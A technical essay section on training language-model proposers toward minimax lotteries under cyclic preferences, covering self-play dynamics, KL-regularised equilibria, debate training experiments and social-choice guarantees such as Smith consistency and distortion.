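If the judge is monotone, simultaneous proposers never name a dominated option in equilibrium. But developers train the proposers' model on the judge's verdicts, and the training may converge to something other than the equilibrium strategy, a minimax lottery, or may not converge at all.

### Self-play on comparisons

When a single model plays both sides, each round of training has three steps:

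1. The current model proposes two options for the same question.
2. The judge compares them.
3. The training algorithm makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely.

The updated model starts the next round. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls its version Self-Play Preference Optimization and proves that one model can play both sides. Two identical models playing each other face the same rewards because C(x, y) = −C(y, x), so they make the same updates and stay identical.

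Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, had already proposed training language models toward the same equilibrium. Both groups wanted an alternative to the usual method, which fits a single score to people's comparisons and trains the model to maximise it. Swamy and colleagues give an example of how the usual method can go wrong. A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. B has the best average result, so a fitted score ranks it first, and a model that maximises the score always outputs B. An opponent that always outputs A then wins 70% of the time. The minimax lottery gives A and B a probability of 5/12 each and C a probability of 1/6.

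One standard version of step 3 multiplies each option's probability by exp(η·r) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the option's average verdict against the current model, and η is the step size. If the judge has a Condorcet winner, that option's r is positive as long as the model sometimes names another option, so the model converges to it if the steps are small enough.

### Why the latest model can circle

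A cycle has no such stopping point. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with binary verdicts, and the model starts by favouring A. C does best against this model, so C becomes more likely. B then does best against a model that favours C, and A against one that favours B. The table follows the standard update with η = 1. (These figures and the derivations below are simple calculations, not published results.)

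| Model | A | B | C | Best option against it | Its average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% | C | 0.25 |
| After 4 updates | 21% | 18% | 61% | B | 0.40 |
| After 9 updates | 14% | 76% | 10% | A | 0.65 |
| After 14 updates | 87% | 7% | 7% | C | 0.80 |
| Average of the first 14 models | 33% | 38% | 29% | A | 0.09 |

After one lap the model favours A again, but much more strongly, so it is easier to beat than when it started. The three rewards always add up to zero, so only the rescaling changes the product of the three probabilities, and it lowers that product at every step. The product is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the model keeps moving away from the equilibrium with each lap. A smaller η slows this drift but does not reverse it.

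The average of the models does much better. If an option kept winning against the models so far, its probability would keep growing, but it cannot exceed 1, which limits how well any option can do against the average. After T updates, an option that started with probability p gains at most ln(1/p)/(ηT) + η/2 against the average. With three equally likely options and η = 0.01, about 22,000 updates bring this limit down to 0.01.

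Swamy and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind for the average of all the models. The error falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of updates, and faster when one option clearly beats the rest. A developer could use the average by storing every model and picking one at random for each question, but that is expensive with large language models.

### Swamy's tests on cyclic preferences

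In their first test on cyclic preferences, Swamy and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose among three options. The judge represented three groups of people, each caring about only one of the three pairs, so changing the group sizes changed the margins. The network trained for 50 million steps, and its reward for each choice was the win rate against 1,000 recent choices. For a range of group sizes, its average choices matched the minimax lottery almost exactly. A network trained on a fitted score typically ended up choosing a single option, even though the researchers kept refitting the score during training.

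However, the reported choices are averages over the whole run, so they confirm the theorem about averages but don't show what the final network would have chosen.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge gave 70% of the weight to the robot's final direction from the start and 30% to its distance, up to a limit. On direction, each run lost to any run that finished in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so the preferences formed a cycle. In equilibrium, the robot should finish far from the start in a random direction. During training, its finishing point moved around a circle instead. Swamy and colleagues note that the robot matched the equilibrium on average, but the model from any one moment would send it in a predictable direction.

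The practical algorithm returns whichever model does best on validation data. This makes sense when one model is better than the rest. When the models beat each other in a cycle, which one does best depends on which opponents the validation data contain, and the theorem about averages does not cover a model chosen this way.

### Dominated options during training

Circling disrupts the balance among A, B and C more than it disrupts the exclusion of dominated options. In the four-option example, A and D get the same verdicts against B and C, but A scores 1 higher than D when the opponent proposes A or D. Each update therefore multiplies the ratio of D's probability to A's by exp(−η(p(A) + p(D))), whether verdicts are binary or graded. If all four options start equally likely and η = 1, D is 61% as likely as A after one update, and the ratio keeps falling.

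If the judge is monotone, training never makes a dominated option more likely relative to the option that dominates it. A model can cycle among A, B and C indefinitely while the probability of D, which is worse in every respect, becomes negligible. The user then gets a somewhat arbitrary member of the cycle, but almost never D.

This argument assumes that training adjusts each option's probability separately, but in a neural network, an update that makes one plan more likely also affects similar plans. A dominated plan often differs from the better one by only a few words, so rewarding the better plan could make both more likely. The ratio of D's probability to A's also barely falls while the model outputs only B and C, and these stretches get longer as the circling grows.

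### A penalty that changes the target

As in the leader and follower methods, Munos and colleagues penalise both sides for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that training started with. If π and π′ are the two sides' lotteries and μ is the reference model's, the first side receives

C(π, π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and τ is the weight of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the probability of each option y is proportional to μ(y)·exp(C(y, π)/τ). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better moves without always choosing the best. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995.

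The penalty makes it possible to stop the circling. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, the current model competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. Training against the blend draws the model back toward the reference at every step, and the final model converges without any averaging. After T updates, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the limit reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, and with τ = 0.01 after about 8 million. (Munos and colleagues count payoffs as win rates, which halves τ compared with the formula above.)

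The model converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, though, which gives some probability to everything that the reference model ever writes, including dominated options. If the reference model is equally likely to write each of the four options and τ = 0.1 in the formula above, D makes up about 1% of proposals. If it writes D ten times as often as each of the others, D makes up about 7%. Without the penalty that stops the circling, self-play would keep reducing D's share relative to A's, because the judge is monotone in both cases.

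The penalty can also keep good options out. In the penalised equilibrium, an option y gains at most τ·ln(1/μ(y)) on average. If the reference model writes a plan one time in a million, this limit is 0.14 at τ = 0.01, but at τ = 0.1 it is above 1 and no longer constrains the gain. The model could then fail to propose a plan that beats almost everything it does propose, because the reference model rarely writes that plan.

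A smaller τ moves the target closer to the original equilibrium but can make learning much harder. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard method's losses during learning can grow exponentially with 1/τ. This happens because the method explores too little, relying on changes in the model itself to produce new responses. The paper's alternative method deliberately searches for responses worth comparing, which removes the exponential growth.

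Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summarizing online posts. They trained versions of the model against opponents that blended the current model with a fixed reference model in different proportions, then had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The best version, whose opponent was mostly the current model, beat ordinary self-play 59.2% of the time and a model trained on a fitted score 59.8% of the time. A version trained only against the reference model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the fitted-score model. Munos and colleagues caution that comparisons with the fitted-score model are not fair, because the two methods learned from different models of human preferences.

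Their results also provide little evidence about cycles. The best version beat all 13 other models, so it was a Condorcet winner. The results contain a few small cycles. In one, the fitted-score model beat self-play, which beat another of the blended versions, which beat the fitted-score model. But no win rate in these cycles was above 51.2%, so chance could explain them.

### Guarantees for the final model

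Other researchers have looked for methods whose final model approaches the original equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an existing method, Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU). OMWU changes the standard update slightly by replacing the latest reward r with a prediction of the next one, calculated as 2r minus the previous reward.

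In the three-option cycle with η = 0.5, a small departure from equal probabilities grows about sevenfold over 50 standard updates but shrinks to about a tenth of its size over 50 optimistic ones.

The next table gives Chen and colleagues' summary of the guarantees for five methods. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) also have guarantees for the final model. SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, has the same full name as Swamy's method, and ONPO is another method based on optimistic updates.

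| Method | Year for language models | Guarantee applies to | Updates needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2024 | average | about 100 times as many |
| MPO | 2024 | final model | about 100 times as many |
| ONPO | 2025 | average | about 10 times as many |
| EGPO | 2025 | final model | about 10 times as many |
| OMWU | 2025 | final model | a fixed number more |

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for OMWU requires an equilibrium that gives every option positive probability, so it does not cover the four-option example or any other game whose equilibrium excludes a dominated option. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues (2020) instead requires a unique equilibrium. The four-option example has one, but the guaranteed speed is exponentially worse. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that OMWU's final model can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games, even with only two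 moves.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated games with 10 options, and with neural networks on games with 100. OMWU converged in all the smaller games and did better than the other methods in the larger ones. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, perhaps because each of their updates requires solving a smaller optimisation problem and the researchers allowed only ten steps for it. They did not have the resources to try OMWU on a language model, so it is still unknown whether it would also do better there.

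#### Turning the average into one model

Another approach keeps the guarantee for averages without storing every past model. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents an algorithm of this kind, Hedged Policy Iteration. It saves samples of behaviour throughout training, then trains one final model to imitate them all. In the exact version of the algorithm, this model behaves like the average, so the guarantee applies to it too. In the version for neural networks, the imitation step is optional, and without it the algorithm returns the latest model.

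A developer could apply the same idea to proposers by saving the options that the model proposes during training, then training a final model to propose them in the same proportions. In the three-option cycle, imitating the first 14 models would reduce an opponent's best average verdict from 0.80 to 0.09.

Colaço Carr and colleagues designed the method for long tasks, in which a system acts many times and the judge compares individual moments. They compared it with Swamy's method on 13 simulated robot tasks, two of which had cyclic preferences. In one, a robot arm had to trace a circle. In the other, a walking robot was at each moment mainly high, fast or stable. The judge preferred high to fast, fast to stable, and stable to high, so the equilibrium is to spend a third of the time in each state.

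Each method ran ten times on every task. Every 200,000 steps, training paused while a fresh opponent was trained to beat the current result, to measure how far the models were from equilibrium. Hedged Policy Iteration approached the equilibrium faster than Swamy's method on both cyclic tasks, including when the judge was a model trained on 100,000 comparisons.

The new method's advantage probably has little to do with cycles. Swamy's method receives one verdict on a whole run and spreads it evenly over the steps, whereas the new method receives verdicts on individual moments. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged those verdicts over longer stretches, the new method's performance fell toward that of Swamy's in most tasks. A debate about a single plan produces only one verdict, so proposers might not gain much from this part of the method.

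### Training debaters to argue

All these experiments train a model to choose, but none includes an argument. Experiments with arguments have mostly tested whether debate helps a judge find the right answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models to debate questions about long texts. Training the debaters to win made judge models more accurate, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not.

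A more recent experiment was much less successful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to the parts of a prover's claim. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover chose which part to break down further, and when the parts were simple enough, stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) decided whether they were true.

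Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In each of up to 100 rounds, the estimator trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Every fifth round, the prover trained by reinforcement learning to expose the estimator's errors, with a penalty for moving away from its starting model.

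Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its divergence from the starting model remained almost zero. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5.

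Guan and Hou conclude that the players settled into degenerate strategies and that the game's incentives do not translate into something models can learn. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, which is that the prover learned little. It hardly moved from its starting point, so it had not settled into a new strategy. The models were small, the debates were shallow and the rewards were noisy, and Guan and Hou themselves say that the results do not refute the protocol. They also planned to compare accuracy with two trained baselines but give no results for this. The experiment does show that a proof about equilibrium is of little use if the rewards are too noisy for the players to learn from.

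### Testing choice under inconsistent preferences

Accuracy on questions with a known answer does not show which options proposers would choose for an inconsistent judge. On a multiple-choice question, a judge who understands the passage prefers the right answer to every other, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Experimenters also usually assign the answers that debaters argue for, so the debaters have no chance to propose a dominated option. Irving and colleagues' digit experiment and the QuALITY questions both have these limits. The experiments by Swamy and colleagues and by Colaço Carr and colleagues test choice under cyclic preferences, but they do not include arguments or count dominated options.

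A direct test would need options whose merits the experimenters know. They could take a plan and write a second version that costs more, takes longer and is less reliable, so that the original dominates it. They could then add rival plans that make the judge's preferences cyclic, and repeat the comparisons to check that the cycle is stable. They would train the proposers to choose plans and argue for them, and mainly measure how often the proposers choose the worse version and how often it wins.

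If the worse version wins regularly, the judge's other verdicts would help to explain why:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The judge prefers the worse version even before the debate | The judge misses the difference or misreads it |
| The judge prefers the better version before the debate and the worse one after it | The arguments mislead the judge |
| The judge prefers the better version directly, but some rival beats it and loses to the worse one | The judge is not monotone |
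| The judge is monotone, but the final model still proposes the worse version | Training is incomplete, or a penalty keeps the model close to its reference |

The experimenters could separate the last two causes by varying the penalty and the starting model. A reference model that often writes the worse version would make the test harder, as it did in the calculation with D. The experimenters should also report results for several models from late in training, and the average, because one model from a circling run could look good or bad by chance.

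Training a fresh opponent against the final model, as Colaço Carr and colleagues did, would measure how far the proposers are from equilibrium. But a weak opponent would miss some ways to beat them, which can make them look closer to equilibrium than they are.

Counting dominated proposals also takes far less data than inferring their frequency from how hard the proposers are to beat. By the earlier bound for imperfect play, it could take about 100 million debates to infer that a heavily beaten dominated option is proposed at most 1% of the time. If the experimenters know which plans are dominated, they can check 300 independent proposals instead. If none is dominated, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, at least for the kinds of question in the test.

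## When the output can be trusted as a choice

Proposers that pass such a test rarely name dominated plans, meaning plans that are worse than some other available plan in every respect. This is a weak guarantee, because a plan that ranks first on one criterion is never dominated, however badly it does on the rest. With many criteria, most plans may be undominated. Before relying on the selected plan, a user would also want to know whether a slightly different judge or list of plans would have led to a similar choice.

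### Small errors in the verdicts

Suppose verdicts are graded, with A beating B by 0.6 and B beating C by 0.2. The table shows how the minimax lottery depends on the verdict between A and C. Where the three verdicts form a cycle, the lottery is calculated with the three-option formula.

| A against C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins by 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A wins by 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
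| C wins by 0.01 | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| C wins by 0.1 | 22% | 11% | 67% |

If A beats C in 55% of comparisons, the proposers always name A. If A wins only 45%, they name C three times as often as A. Almost all of this change happens when A and C tie exactly, where any lottery that names A at least a quarter of the time and C otherwise is minimax.

Brandt notes that the set of minimax lotteries is upper hemi-continuous, so a very small change in the verdicts cannot produce a lottery far from every one that was minimax before. The output therefore changes abruptly only where several lotteries are minimax, as at this tie. Exact ties are rare, but two good plans may be close enough to a tie that sampling error could reverse the verdict.

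Dudík and colleagues found that small errors affect the lottery's performance much less than its probabilities. To see why, suppose every measured verdict is within e of the true one, and p is the minimax lottery for the measured verdicts. Against any option y, p's average score on the measured verdicts is at least zero. Correcting the verdicts changes this average by at most e, so no option truly beats p by more than e on average. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) calls such a lottery ε-maximal, but it measures the shortfall in win rates, so its ε is half of e.

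In the example, mistaking a win by 0.1 for a loss by 0.1 is an error of 0.2. If C really wins but the measurements favour A, the proposers always name A, and C beats their lottery by 0.1. If A really wins but the measurements favour C, A beats their lottery by 0.13. Both margins are small, so a user can trust that the judge would not strongly prefer some other plan to the lottery. But the user cannot trust that the plan drawn from it is the judge's favourite, and the two plans could be as different as a bridge and a tunnel even if the judge only slightly prefers one to the other.

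There are ways to make the output less sensitive. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst case over a set of possible comparison functions. If the verdict between A and C could lie anywhere between a win by 0.1 and a loss by 0.1, this rule names each of them half the time, and no option can beat that lottery by more than 0.05. (This and the other worked examples below are simple calculations, not published results.)

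The penalty for moving away from a reference model also smooths the output. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that names A, B and C equally often, reversing the verdict lowers A's probability from 74% to 41%, instead of from 100% to 22%. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that Korkmaz has proved several guarantees for this penalised equilibrium, including that voters can gain little by misreporting their preferences. As before, the drawback is that the proposers sometimes name options that the original lottery would exclude.

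Lotteries that use scores can be unstable too. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) examined two existing partly random methods for selecting papers or grant proposals, including one from the Swiss National Science Foundation. On real review data, changing one reviewer's score by a single step could greatly change a proposal's chance of selection. A method designed to be smooth was much more stable for the same loss in selection quality.

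### Added options and near copies

When a new option is added, the old lottery stays minimax unless the new option beats it on average. If the new option does beat it, and the old lottery was the only minimax lottery, the new minimax lottery must include the new option. A minimax lottery that left it out would also be minimax for the old options, so it would be the old lottery, which the new option beats.

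Adding an option can also lead the proposers to name an old one that they never named before. If only A and B are available, both proposers always name A. Adding C, which beats A by 0.1, raises B's probability from zero to 11% because B beats C. The judge still prefers A to B as strongly as before.

The available options also depend on which plans the proposers can generate. A more capable model may generate more plans, so replacing the model can change the output even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

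*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* claims that adding close variants of one option does not change the probabilities of unrelated options. This contradicts what Halpern and colleagues say about near copies in their SIGecom Exchanges survey.

An example supports Halpern and colleagues. Suppose A beats C by only 0.01, so the proposers always name A. Now add A2, a small rewording of A that beats A by 0.02, loses to C by 0.01, and does as well as A against B. Every verdict on A2 is within 0.02 of the matching verdict on A. But A beats C, C beats A2, and A2 beats A, so adding A2 raises the probability that the proposers name C from zero to 50%. They name each version of A a quarter of the time.

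The lottery's protection against variants does not apply here, because some judges rank C between A and A2. Near copies are still harmless in the same limited sense as small errors. If we count A2 as A, the proof about errors shows that no option beats the combined lottery by more than 0.02. So near copies can change the lottery a lot only if very different lotteries over the original options were already almost equally hard to beat.

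A designer could try to group similar plans before the debate. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, do something similar when fitting a single score to comparisons. They weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so responses in a crowded region count for less. They prove that near copies then have little effect on the scores. But the method needs a measure of distance between responses, and two plans with almost the same wording can have very different consequences.

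### Compromises

Adding a compromise can end a cycle. Suppose A, B and C rank on each criterion as they do in the four-option example, leaving out D. A plan scores 10 on the criterion where it ranks first, 1 where it ranks second and 0 where it ranks last.

| Plan | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Compromise K | 2 | 2 | 2 |

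K beats each of the others on two criteria out of three, so it is a Condorcet winner and both proposers always name it. But K is a poor compromise, because it scores only 2 on every criterion, while choosing A, B or C at random gives an average of 3.7 on each. The verdicts would be the same if K scored 9 on every criterion, which would make it an excellent compromise.

This adapts an example by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who concluded that voters should be able to vote for lotteries as well as for single candidates. A proposer could then suggest drawing lots among A, B and C, which beats K on all three criteria when the judge compares average scores. The earlier result that lotteries based on graded verdicts are efficient was based on how often a person preferred one lottery's option to the other's, not by how much. Garrabrant's idea requires the judge to say how much better one option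 is than another.

Lotteries can also form cycles. A coin toss between A and B averages 5.5, 5 and 0.5 on the three criteria, so it beats the equal lottery on two of them. Garrabrant therefore proposed a lottery over lotteries that beats or draws with every other, called a maximal lottery-lottery. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* explains that one always exists if voters can choose only from a finite list of lotteries, by the same argument as for single options. If every possible lottery is allowed, the list is infinite and a tiny change in a lottery can turn a win into a loss, so the standard theorems do not apply.

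Garrabrant could not prove that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists, but the finite version is enough for practical use. He computed it for three candidates and three voters at two levels of detail, and each candidate's probability differed by at most 0.003 between the two. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, by lorxus, claims to prove existence, but it replaces Garrabrant's definition of when one lottery beats another, so the original question remains open.

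### Whether a cycle is a mistake

How to respond to a cycle depends partly on whether it shows that the judge has made a mistake. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that it does. The philosopher Larry Temkin disagrees and holds that "better than" itself can be intransitive. On his view, an option's value may depend on what we compare it with, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

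Temkin describes choosing a fireplace for his home. Paying over $800 for a basic model seemed better than going without one, and a slightly more comfortable model seemed worth over $300 more. But $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace, so having none seemed better than buying the second model.

*Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz 2022) argues that such a cycle doesn't require values to change from one comparison to the next. Each option can have a fixed cost and a fixed level of comfort, where cost decides if the difference in cost is large and comfort decides otherwise. Muñoz also gives an example with the same structure as A, B and C, in which three people rank snacks and the better snack is the one most of them prefer. The cycle comes from the rule for combining the fixed scores.

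Muñoz says that almost every philosopher who discusses transitivity accepts it. He does not defend counting criteria either, since he finds it ridiculous to insist that an option must be better overall when it is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third. He leaves open whether a more plausible rule could also produce cycles. Someone who believes in real cycles can reply to the money pump that a judgement may be accurate even if acting on it repeatedly loses money. But they still have to explain how to choose when every option is worse than some other option.

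A cycle in who beats whom need not be a cycle in what is better. Muñoz repeats an example of Temkin's with three dice:

| Die | Faces | Usually beats | Average roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2 | B | 4.00 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 | C | 3.67 |
| C | 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | A | 3.67 |

This cycle involves no mistake. No die is best for someone who wins money by rolling higher than an opponent, but A is the best die on average for someone who is paid a dollar for each point. A judge who compares plans by counting the criteria each one wins may be treating a choice about how much each plan delivers as a contest over which plan wins more often. Asking what the plan is for could then remove the cycle without changing any facts.

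### Keeping the lottery

If the judge cannot rank the options, one response is to accept the lottery. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* considers three people who disagree as Condorcet's voters do. It argues that a system that respects their diversity should treat the options alike, as the equal lottery does. Halpern and colleagues add that any single answer must break the cycle somewhere.

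However, when one person judges, giving plans A and B the same chance does not treat anyone more fairly, because fairness is owed to people rather than plans. The user still receives one plan, and the judge prefers some other available plan to it. If the cycle in the judge's preferences comes from a mistake, the lottery does not correct it.

A defender of the lottery can answer that, without more information, every way of choosing within the cycle is arbitrary. A lottery at least prevents anyone from deciding the outcome by choosing the order of comparisons, as the organiser of a knockout tournament can. This is a reason to prefer a lottery to a hidden arbitrary choice, but it is still worth looking for more information.

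### Asking the judge to resolve the cycle

A developer could instead show the judge the three verdicts and ask which one to change. The answer may depend on which comparison the developer asks about. In the four-option example with binary verdicts, reversing any one of the three verdicts among A, B and C breaks their cycle.

| Verdict the judge reverses | What the proposers name afterwards |
|---|---|
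| A over B | B, C and D, each a third of the time |
| B over C | C |
| C over A | A |

In the first case, the attempt at consistency makes the result worse. The proposers never name A but often name D, which A beats on every criterion. The judge now prefers B to A but still prefers D to B, so the judge is no longer monotone. Whoever influences the choice of question also influences the outcome, as does whoever controls the order of proposals.

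The best reply to this objection is to have the judge revise the reason for the verdict as well as the verdict. If the judge decides that criterion 2 should outweigh the other two together, that rule applies to every pair, so B beats D as well as A. More generally, a judge who adds up weighted scores has no cycles and always prefers a dominating option to the one it dominates. But some judges may have no such weights to report, and asking them to invent some would hide the problem.

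If the judge discovers a cycle late in training, the proposers will already have learned from the earlier verdicts. A developer with records of those verdicts can correct them and repeat the training, but this may take a lot of resources. Checking a sample of plans for cycles before training would take fewer, although proposers may later find plans that create new cycles.

### Letting proposers say that nothing is best

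Irving and colleagues allow a proposer to argue that the options are too dissimilar to compare. Treating this answer as another option does not work, because both proposers always choose it if the judge gives it the same positive verdict against every plan, and never choose it if the verdict is always negative.

The reward should therefore depend on the argument. One proposer could claim that no plan is best, and the other would have to name a plan as the best. The first would win if it could then name another plan that the judge prefers. If different plans never tie, the claim succeeds against perfect play exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, by the same reasoning as in the two-move holiday debate.

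The drawback is that the user may have to act anyway. If doing nothing is worse than A on every criterion, an answer that leads the user to do nothing produces a dominated outcome. A shortlist would be more useful. In the four-option example, the proposer could say that A, B and C form a cycle and that A is better than D in every respect. The user would learn that D is a mistake and that the remaining choice depends on how they weigh the criteria.

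Irving and colleagues warn that developers might not notice if a proposer gave a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent could not win by pointing this out. Developers would notice if the proposers instead pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless.

### Guarantees for panels

A panel's verdicts may form a cycle because its members disagree, even though each member is consistent, so there may be no mistake to correct. Several recent papers are about what training toward the equilibrium can guarantee in that case.

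The Smith set is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. When there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that option. A method is Smith consistent if it is guaranteed to select an option from this set. lorxus gives a short proof that minimax lotteries are Smith consistent.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study which payoffs preserve the guarantees. They let the payoff be any function Ψ of the win rate t and assume that different options never tie.

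- **Condorcet consistency** requires Ψ(t) to be below Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below one half, and at least Ψ(1/2) whenever t is above it.
- **Smith consistency** also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), if Ψ is continuous at one half. A win by some margin must then be worth exactly as much as a loss by the same margin costs.

A model that predicts the panel's verdicts can get every margin wrong and still lead the proposers to the Condorcet winner, provided it predicts the right winner of each comparison and rates identical options as equal. The first condition is easy to meet, but Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee the second. Averaging a model's predictions over both orders of presentation would restore it.

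In the holiday example, suppose the three Alaska itineraries beat one another in a circle by 0.4, and each beats Bali by 0.1. With the usual payoffs, simultaneous proposers never name Bali. But suppose the first proposer gains nothing when its option wins and still loses the full margin when its option is beaten. If the second proposer names each itinerary a third of the time, the first proposer loses 0.13 on average by naming an itinerary and only 0.1 by naming Bali. In equilibrium, the first proposer always names Bali, even though Bali loses to every other option.

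Smith consistency does not exclude every dominated option. The Smith set in the four-option example contains all four options, including D, because D beats B. Excluding D requires the stronger result about covered options.

Nor does Smith consistency determine how often the proposers name each option. Shi and colleagues show that margins, binary verdicts and the logarithm of the odds of winning all meet the requirement. For the earlier panel of five judges, these payoffs give three lotteries:

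| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Logarithm of the odds | 18% | 18% | 63% |
| Binary verdict | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Some designers want a system to give each answer in proportion to its support, which researchers call preference matching. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee this in general. If there are only two options and 60% of the panel prefers A to B, matching would mean naming A 60% of the time. But A is the Condorcet winner, so the proposers always name it, and the other 40% may get nothing they want on any such question. A minimax lottery therefore does not generally give each group its share.

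Distortion is the worst-case ratio, discussed earlier, between the value of the best option and the value people receive. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the equilibrium still achieves the best possible distortion when there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as long as the comparison is with policies that stay equally close to that model. For the usual methods, which fit a score or optimise it indirectly, such a penalty can make distortion grow exponentially with η (the reliability of people's choices), or even without limit, depending on which pairs people compare.

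Even the best possible ratio can mean a large loss, because comparisons don't measure how much people care. If half a panel picks x over y, everyone might be indifferent, or the panel might be split between people who strongly want x and people who strongly want y. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can, under fairly mild assumptions. Designers could then aim for the highest average value, or give more weight to the people who would do worst. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

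These guarantees also depend on the model that replaces the panel. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues proved a fitted score can rank one option above another even if every person prefers the second. This can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the weights that best fit all the comparisons may get a unanimous one wrong. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The proof doesn't cover models that predict comparisons directly, but a designer who trains a substitute judge should still check that it prefers the option the whole panel prefers.
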